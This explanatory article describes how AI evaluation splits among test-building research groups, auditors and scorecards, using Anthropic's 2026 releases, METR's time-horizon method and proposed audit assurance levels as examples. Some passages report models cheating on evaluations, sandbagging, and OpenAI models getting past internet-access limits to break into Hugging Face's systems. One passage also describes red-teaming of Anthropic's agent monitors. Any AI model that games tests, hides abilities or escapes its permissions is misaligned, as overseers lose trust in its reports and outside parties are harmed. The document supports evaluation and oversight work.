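# Dividing the work of AI evaluation among research groups, paid auditors and public scorecards

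## The three jobs and who does them

AI evaluation is the structured attempt to find out what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards stop it from doing. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, do most of this work on their own systems, and outside organisations do the rest. Research groups invent tests, auditors check a company's claims using information the public cannot see, and other bodies publish scores or grades that anyone can read. Some organisations do two of these jobs. One release in 2026 shows how the work fits together.

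### One release, from June to November 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, released a new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that catch requests in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the relevant filters lifted, went to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic (2026) reported in its system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, that it had run most of the evaluations in-house. The company judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. Employees had used the model extensively before release and recorded concrete shortcomings, and the company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it could attribute to AI. An outsider could not have repeated the employees' observations, and would have needed Anthropic's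 internal data to check the claim about its pace of progress.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, tested Mythos 5 before its release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic cited the result as consistent with its own. The results do agree, but METR's offers only weak support because it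 did not find the limit of the model's abilities and relied partly on a small amount of evidence that Anthropic had supplied.

Public testers had a harder time. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards redirected some requests to a less capable model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, 100% of requests were redirected, so any score reported for Fable 5 would have measured the other model.

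In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade among nine companies. Seven outside experts judged each company on 37 indicators. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the new system card existed, so the grade reflects Anthropic's practices and does not assess Fable 5.

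Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from the company's models as a whole, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, is acceptably low. METR reviewed two parts of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the part on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

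Anthropic gave METR more access for the other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), sharing a private version of the report and extensive further data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR based this disagreement on far more of the company's own evidence than it had in June, and the finding is sharper than any it could make then. The two results are not exactly comparable, since the August report covered more than one model and Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report.

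### What each job produces

Method development means designing, validating and publishing tests that others can run. It includes METR's software tasks and the discovery that they were no longer hard enough. Other evaluators use this work, whether they are a developer's internal team, a government institute or an auditor. A research group can do much of it without any company's confidential information. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports, three of which METR produced with no company involvement. All three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models).

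In an audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. The auditor's conclusion is for people who will never see the evidence, such as customers, investors, insurers and regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power went into training), and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. The paper also attaches an assurance level to the result, a stated degree of confidence that depends on the access and checking behind it.

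By their definition, full auditing of frontier developers "does not yet exist". Yet they count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. Three of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, so that classification calls for some care, but it seems fair. The reviewers saw non-public material and judged the company's argument, but they covered only one document. A full audit would cover the whole company, including its security and decision-making. The autumn reviews are also best understood as partial audits. Developers tend to describe the purpose of outside reviews more modestly. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, presents third-party assessments as a complement to internal teams that can, where appropriate, confirm claims and supply missing expertise.

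A public scorecard compares models or developers on common criteria and publishes the results as test scores or grades. Because the same criteria must apply to every company, the publisher works mainly from what every company discloses. For its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute used model documentation, research papers and benchmark results, along with a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria to assess twelve companies' published safety frameworks, which are written plans for managing catastrophic risk. A framework can show what a company has committed to do, but a reader without inside access cannot confirm that the company does it.

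In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) observed that people in the field use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. She worried that a legislature could require an "audit", get a box-ticking exercise, and believe that it had achieved something. Her team sorted hundreds of assessment efforts by breadth and by independence. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for instance, requires an independent check of one bias metric, which gives comparable numbers across firms but is poorly suited to finding a new form of discrimination. A company's own testers can explore widely before release but have little independence.

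In this scheme, assessors' independence depends more on how much the developer controls than on which organization they work for. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025), the written report behind Bogen's talk, asks whether the developer controls which systems the assessors examine, what questions they may ask, and whether their findings are published. METR's October review scores poorly on the last of these because Anthropic had a veto, though it never used it.

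### Producing facts and judging them

Each of the three jobs consists of smaller tasks, which can differ considerably between two pieces of work with the same label. In September, METR (2026) published a pre-release evaluation of a successor model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The June evaluation had relied chiefly on METR's own tests, but this one relied primarily on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

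Buck Shlegeris (2026), who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguished fact generation from evidence analysis in a post on the forum LessWrong. Fact generation means producing new evidence, for example by running a test or attacking a safeguard. Evidence analysis means judging what existing evidence, much of it supplied by the developer, shows about risk. METR mostly generated facts about the model in June and mostly analysed them in September.

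Shlegeris doubts that one project, or even one organisation, should both run the tests and assess the overall risk, because the skills seem to him plausibly very different. He also suspects that during the period of greatest risk, outsiders will generate only a small subset of the facts that matter, and developers will report the rest. The overall assessment would then depend only indirectly on any single test result, so the assessor would gain little from working alongside the tester. For example, he sees no particular use in having penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, work for the organisation that writes the overall risk assessment.

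He presents this as a suspicion and offers no data for it. The Mythos 5.1 evaluation fits the forecast well. He criticises Brundage and colleagues for conflating the two activities. They would have auditors rely less on company statements as the assurance level rises, until at the top level they can rule out materially significant deception. To do that, an auditor must generate some facts or bring in a subcontractor who can. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far an analyst can trust what a developer hands over. The point about skills is also open to challenge. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators understand how evaluations can go wrong, and running evaluations is an obvious way to learn that.

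Shlegeris then classified thirteen kinds of project. For each, he recorded the type of work, whether the published conclusion depends on facts the report omits, whose secrets those facts are, and how easily a reader can compare developers. Seven of his entries show the range.

| Project | Type of work | Whose secrets lie behind the conclusion | Comparison between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Fact generation | The assessor's | Easy |
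| Security penetration tests | Fact generation | The company's | Hard |
| Evaluation of DeepSeek by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Fact generation | No one's | Easy |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Evidence analysis | The company's | Hard |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Both | The company's, to a slight degree | Very hard, deliberately |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Evidence analysis | No one's | Easy |
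| SaferAI's ratings of risk management | Evidence analysis | No one's | Easy |

METR's sabotage review is an example of evidence analysis. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11, 2026, and a revised version on March 3. METR (2026) reviewed both and published an appendix on the differences between its two reviews. In May, METR (2026) followed the same procedure, issuing an original and an updated review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's February risk report. The reviewer and the company thus exchange drafts, and the report can change before the final version is public.

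For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their own companies. Shlegeris counts the report as both fact generation and evidence analysis, which makes it an awkward case for anyone who wants to keep the two apart. He links the difficulty of comparing the four companies to the purpose of the exercise, because a developer has less to lose by sharing private information if the result will not become a ranking.

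His distinction does not separate the three jobs, because a confidential review and a public grade both count as evidence analysis, although the review relies on secrets and the grade on published documents. The jobs also depend on one another. The Future of Life Institute's indicators include scores on safety benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project, which builds tests and publishes results, and whether a company admits outside testers before release. A company's grade may therefore depend on a test that one organisation designed and on access that another negotiated.

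### METR's answer in 2024

In 2023 METR's founding team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people came to regard METR as an auditor. METR rejected that label in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024). Its top priority was the science of evaluations, and it did not need to be an auditor to succeed at that. It wanted to build procedures that a government, a developer's internal team or another outside group could use.

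METR also described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, and explained why nobody should say that it had "audited" the models. A non-disclosure agreement covered the work, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the findings would affect release decisions. METR's access was also too limited. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further to bring out particular abilities), and it never received the final version, which had improvements relevant to some of the weaknesses the team had observed.

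By that standard, the November 2026 review is much closer to an audit, because METR examined extensive internal data, published its findings, and could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact.

In the 2024 statement, METR said that it might take on third-party evaluations, depending partly on whether governments required companies to give access and whether it could hire enough people without weakening its research. Few people were able to do the work, which is a practical argument for separating the roles, independent of conflicts of interest. METR (2025) later added risk assessment as a separate workstream, and in October 2026 some of its staff became embedded evaluators at Anthropic, with access close to an employee's.

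### The organisations now

An asterisk in the table marks an organisation that does more than one job. The middle column includes partial audits and pre-release tests that depend on a developer's cooperation, because a column for full audits would be empty.

| Organisation | Method development | Audit or partial check | Public scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR* | Tests of long software and research tasks | Reviews of developers' risk reports | |
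| Apollo Research* | Tests for covert scheming by models | Pilots with developers | |
| SecureBio* | Tests of biological risk | Evaluator for Anthropic | |
| UK AI Security Institute* | Dangerous-capability tests | Pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | |
| US CAISI* | | Pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | Published evaluation of DeepSeek |
| Accenture | | Evaluator for Anthropic | |
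| Stanford's HELM project* | Safety benchmarks | | Published model scores |
| Future of Life Institute | | | Company grades |
| SaferAI | | | Ratings of safety frameworks |

The two institutes in the table are government bodies, Accenture is a consulting firm, and the others are nonprofits or university projects. Most of the overlap is between building tests and checking developers. The pool of specialists is small. METR and SecureBio, for example, also supplied speakers for the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, which released a standard for independent evaluations. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, so it has less of a financial conflict than an auditor paid by the company it examines, but it still needs developers to give it access. An organisation that builds a test, uses it on a company that controls its access, and then judges that company publicly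 knows a lot about the subject but has several reasons to be careful about what it says. This raises the question of which jobs one organisation can combine.

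## How research groups develop tests that others can use

An auditor can take over a research group's test only if another team can run it and get similar results. So besides writing the tasks, the group has to work out what a score means and record enough detail for others to reproduce the score.

### From a threat to a protocol

Test builders start with a way an AI system could lead to harm and narrow it to a question that an experiment can answer. For example, the question of whether AI could help somebody build a biological weapon is too broad, but a team can measure whether a chatbot makes people without laboratory training better at fixing a failed experiment. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford, includes this narrowing in test development, along with writing questions and deciding how to assess the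 results.

The team then needs tasks that stand in for the threat. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to grow a dangerous pathogen, so they use harmless procedures that require similar skills. In a human-uplift study, they give the model to some participants and compare their results with those of participants without it. A written quiz costs less, but a model can answer every question correctly and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. Some gap between the task and the threat remains even if the team does everything else carefully.

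Skilled people also attempt the tasks, because a raw score is hard to interpret on its own. If a model solves 60% of a set of problems, what that score means depends on whether professionals solve 30% or 95%, and on how long they take.

Models often fail at first for reasons that have little to do with ability. Elicitation means removing those obstacles to get the model's best performance. The team tries different prompts, supplies tools, and usually wraps the model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and work through many steps. Sometimes the team also fine-tunes the model. How much elicitation is needed depends on what an attacker could do. Thurnherr and colleagues want test builders to have fine-tuning access when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then fine-tune it. They would treat some closed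 models the same way, since weights can leak.

A program can score some results, for example by checking whether code runs correctly. Others need human graders, who cost more and may disagree. Either way, somebody has to check for cheating, since a model may find a way to score well without doing the task. The team then estimates the error. Some of it comes from chance, because the number of tasks and runs is limited. The rest comes from the test's design, for example from using unusually slow human participants, and testing more models will not reduce it.

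Finally, the team writes a protocol covering the tasks, the human results, the scaffold, the limits on time and computing, and the rules for discarding a run. Developers already report benchmark scores under inconsistent settings, and releasing a test without a protocol encourages this.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, went through all of these steps. It addresses the threat of AI that can carry out long pieces of technical work without people, including research on AI itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has a given chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

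METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a team could divide them up. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

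To find out how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of two and eight hours, this is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

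METR does elicitation on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures that seem spurious. It then moves to a separate, larger test set, because tuning the scaffold on the scored tasks would inflate the result. The model gets six independent runs at each task, with limits on time and on how much text it may process. Language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks or the tasks need repair.

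METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a regression on the logarithm of task time, so each doubling of the time counts as an equal step. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, in minutes. A larger a means a more capable model, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50% when the exponent is zero, which happens when log₂ t = a/b, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

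Take an invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. Dividing gives 7, and 2⁷ is 128, so the model's 50% horizon is two hours and eight minutes. The rest of its curve looks like this:

| Human time | log₂ t | a − b × log₂ t | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 34 hours 8 minutes | 11 | −2.4 | 8% |

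The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds. METR publishes the 50% and 80% figures but not a 99% figure, which would need many more very short tasks and would be far more sensitive to a few broken tasks.

A 50% chance on the curve is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore a fairly poor guide to whether it can do a particular two-hour job.

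### How much error the number carries

The choice of tasks greatly affects time horizon estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which would take the horizon from two hours and 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, although the model had not changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time for models since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

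The shape of the curve is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. His model also made better predictions on held-out data. These results mean that equal distances on the time axis of METR's chart do not always represent equal progress, particularly among weaker models.

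The measured times people take to complete tasks are another source of error. In the 2026 LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times and for human attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A two-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

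If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too. The ratios between models' horizons stay the same, and so does the doubling time, which depends only on those ratios. An error factor that varies with task length would change the doubling time. METR may, for example, have had stronger people attempt its harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

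The human times may be too short or too long. Averaging only the successful attempts makes tasks look quicker than they are, and counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert at work, because the people it hires, whom it compares to new employees or freelancers, lack the background that someone in the job would have. The trend is much safer to use than any single horizon, which is what an auditor would rely on when writing a threshold in hours into a company's safety policy.

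### The results of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest figures on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Growing from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over that period. This is a little slower than METR's rate, but the two endpoints come from different sets of tasks, so they need not fit the trend exactly.

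The new doubling time is also about three weeks longer than the 89 days METR gave in January for models since 2024. This difference is weak evidence that progress has slowed, because adding tasks to the suite had moved the estimate by almost the same amount.

The full title of the November post adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", a problem METR's staff had faced all year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that models had nearly exhausted the existing suite of tasks. The suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human completion times for the long ones were more often guesses. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

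Longer tasks help, but calibrating them takes a lot of specialist time. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks add up to 3,200 hours. Comparing models with people is also becoming less informative. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so human results on those tasks usually no longer mark a level that models have yet to reach.

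Computers cannot score some tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then graded, and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. The same article says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These two accounts of the design task are hard to reconcile, but in both, people still do most of the work of inventing tests for now. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

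This affects how widely the 27-hour figure applies. METR had already found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. In November, OpenAI reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the real work its employees assign, according to Newsroom America. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the gap.

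### Where the handover fails

Sharing test software is easier than sharing the skill to use it well. In January METR moved its tasks to Inspect, a framework for running evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute publishes, so another team that already uses Inspect has less to learn. The team still has to elicit the model's best performance, and much of that skill lies in small decisions, such as whether a failure is spurious and what change to the scaffold would fix it. Epoch AI notes that most models in the earlier measurements used one standard scaffold, but that METR modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. A team that ran the standard version on those models would not have repeated METR's test.

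Poor elicitation tends to make a model look weaker than it is, so an auditor may wrongly report that a dangerous ability is absent. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed, including the technical approach, the developers' expertise and the access they had. Some elicitation also requires repeated work on the particular model, so building the test can require as much access as running it, however well the test is documented.

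A test can also be out of date by the time an auditor adopts it. In June 2026, METR found that its hardest software tasks were too easy to show the limits of Claude Mythos 5. An auditor who had spent months learning to run those tasks would have had the same problem. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow roughly tenfold in a year. The auditor therefore needs a continuing supply of new tasks and an ongoing relationship with whoever makes them.

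Test developers also have a reason not to share their tasks. If questions or solutions get into a model's training data, the model may remember answers it could not have worked out, and its score will be too high. METR keeps some tasks private for this reason and, when it tests open models through outside hosting companies, requires a host that retains no data. But outsiders cannot easily check tasks they have never seen. Sharing the tasks with a few trusted auditors is a reasonable compromise, although each additional recipient, and each developer whose systems process the tasks, could leak them.

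Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with, because they could behave better than usual or hide an ability even if the tasks and scoring are sound. Researchers have shown that people can prompt or train language models to conceal specific capabilities or hit a chosen score, which the field calls sandbagging. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and recorded many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An auditor who receives only the tasks would need the developer's help to get the model's reasoning and the answers to those questions.

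### Who should build which test

Who builds a test matters more if the test does not work well in other settings. Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to develop one. A government institute can develop a test itself, which gives it independence and access to classified information but uses a lot of public resources. It can also work with contracted experts, which adds their knowledge but requires more coordination. Public bodies or companies can give grants to outside groups, which encourages experiment and replication but gives the funder less control over quality. Finally, the AI developer can build the test cheaply and with great expertise, but it would be testing a product it wants to sell.

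To choose between them, the memo adapts a framework from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries. Government played a larger role where potential harm to outsiders was severe, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were costly to verify. The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure whether the arrangement works, so it is a sensible starting point rather than proof.

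The memo's summary promises nine criteria, although its list numbers eight. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary subject expertise is
- whether the work needs classified or otherwise sensitive information
- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how well the builder's incentives match the public's interest in preventing the harm

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires
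- what it costs to develop
- what technical skills it takes
- how easily outsiders can verify that the test works

Decision-makers first ask who is capable of building the test, which depends mostly on expertise, information and access. They then ask which of the capable builders would be quickest and which are independent enough for the risk in question. If the best-placed builder has a conflict of interest, they also ask whether a public body would notice that a test did not work, and how long that would take.

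The memo applies this to a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons. The same questions work for coding tasks like METR's, though the memo has no coding example.

| Consideration | Detailed bioweapons instructions | Long coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Rare, much of it in government | Common in companies and research groups |
| Sensitive information | Possibly classified | Little, apart from keeping the answers private |
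| Access to the model | Extensive, close to its inner workings | Ordinary access for most tasks |
| Possible harm to outsiders | High | High if the score informs judgements about automated AI research |
| Ease of verification | Low, with few standards | High where a program scores the result |
| Best builder | Government institute | Outside groups on grants, plus developers whose tests others can rerun |

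Few organisations outside government could build the bioweapons test, so the first step nearly settles who should build it. For a human-uplift study that also concerns biology but uses only unclassified material, Thurnherr and colleagues would instead have public bodies fund several outside groups and perhaps require developers to build verifiable tests of their own. They recommend the same for tests of cyber misuse that need no access to a model's inner workings. Some contributors worked at Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, which stood to gain from such funding or from a larger public role, but the paper's reasoning does not depend on which groups receive the money.

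Many organisations pass the first step for the coding test, so the choice depends on the second. Developers would probably be fastest, and speed matters a lot when horizons double every few months. But they also have reasons to want particular results, because a high score helps to sell a model and a low one may keep it below a threshold in the company's own safety policy. The memo gives no weights for urgency and independence, and its contributors say the framework is not detailed enough to make every decision. Automatic scoring eases the conflict because an outsider can rerun a developer's test and check whether it works. That protection is weaker for the open-ended research tasks METR has begun to add, where the score depends on a grader's judgement, so the case for an independent builder is stronger there.

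## How an audit of an AI developer is carried out

An auditor examines test scores, reads the developer's internal documents, and questions its staff, then decides whether the evidence as a whole supports what the company has told the public. AI auditing has no settled procedure yet, but the main proposals and the partial audits of 2025 and 2026 involve much the same steps.

### From a claim to a dated conclusion

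The auditor and the developer first settle which claims the audit will cover. "Our models are safe" is too vague to check, so someone has to break it into statements that evidence could support or undermine. Anthropic did this itself in the misalignment part of its August 2026 Risk Report, which rests on eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed has four supporting claims. A reviewer who rejects one of those four can say how much that weakens the argument.

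They then agree on criteria. Brundage and colleagues draw these from the company's own safety and security policies, the regulations that apply to it, and the industry's best practices. The choice of criteria matters because a company can comply fully with a weak policy. Auditors should also be free to define their own metrics, since a company can choose ones that make it look good.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evidence gathered through access to a developer's infrastructure, its staff and its documents. Infrastructure includes monitoring systems, internal models and the sandboxes that are supposed to contain those models. Evaluators can check each kind of evidence against the others. For example, a policy may require an engineer to look at every alarm from a monitoring system. The logs show whether anyone did, and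 if not, an interview may explain why. The paper proposes that the developer give evaluators anything they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should then share with them.

Auditors can test a developer's claims by attacking its systems or by checking its evidence. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of how staff used its models to argue that catastrophic risk from those models automating research was very low. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

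METR agreed with the February conclusion anyway, because its own evaluations supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. An auditor needs to report both whether the conclusion is right and whether the company's evidence supports it, because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method may use the same method on a more dangerous model.

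Before publication, the developer reads a draft and corrects factual errors, such as a misread column. The difficulty is to allow this without letting the company soften the verdict, for example by asking the auditor to change "serious concern" to "some concern". In the October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to wording and method after feedback from the company. An auditor can let readers judge such changes by publishing the versions from before and after, as METR did in the spring.

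Finally, the auditor states a conclusion, how confident the auditor is in it, and when it stops applying. A developer can change a filter or give a model a new tool within days of an audit, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically if one stops being true. They propose reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, investigating after a major release or serious incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing systems automatically.

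METR's four-company *Frontier Risk Report* had an assessment window of February 16 to March 16, 2026. In an earlier report, Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models would also hold for future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A condition like this is more useful than a fixed date, provided someone checks whether each new model meets it.

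Charnock and colleagues propose that, after publication, the developer issue a follow-up report listing the recommendations it intends to adopt and how it plans to adopt them. Otherwise, readers may learn about a fault and never find out whether the company fixed it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues differ in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. A higher level does not mean the company is safer, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

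| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Written statements about training, and most of what happens elsewhere in the company | Feasible, with early pilots done |
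| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the records genuine | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, and any area of concern | Little, though an elaborate deception might survive | Not yet feasible |
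| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Nothing that could hide a materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

The lower two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate fraud. At AAL-1, for instance, an auditor tests the model it receives and largely has to assume that customers get the same one. At AAL-2, the auditor can check this by comparing statistical signatures of the two models. It also reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations to check that staff ran them as described, and looks for sandbagging, which a model's answers alone may not reveal.

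The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. It also recommends that those leading developers help pilot AAL-3 and later AAL-4. Each higher level takes more time for both sides and exposes more secrets, so a light audit may be enough where a wrong conclusion would do little harm. The paper predicts that some future systems will need the highest level, which it calls "treaty-grade", a term that suggests use between parties who have no reason to trust each other.

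The recommendation seems sensible, but AAL-1 offers the public little. It is best at finding mistakes made by a company that is trying to be accurate. The paper says a higher level may be appropriate where the company has a strong incentive to cut corners, but nobody can yet deliver the levels that deal properly with deception.

### Why the audit should cover the whole company

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an auditor can make an "abstraction error," which means treating one part of a company as enough to judge the whole. An auditor who makes this error may assess a model correctly but still be wrong about the company that built it.

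A developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor who examines only the flagship model may miss a riskier one. The audited model may also behave differently in use if the developer has since changed its instructions, filters or tools. Safe parts can combine into an unsafe system, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of an agent that works through a long chain of smaller steps. A company can also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters.

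In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The order of events supports the paper's conclusion, although Apollo had an interest in it, having already taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

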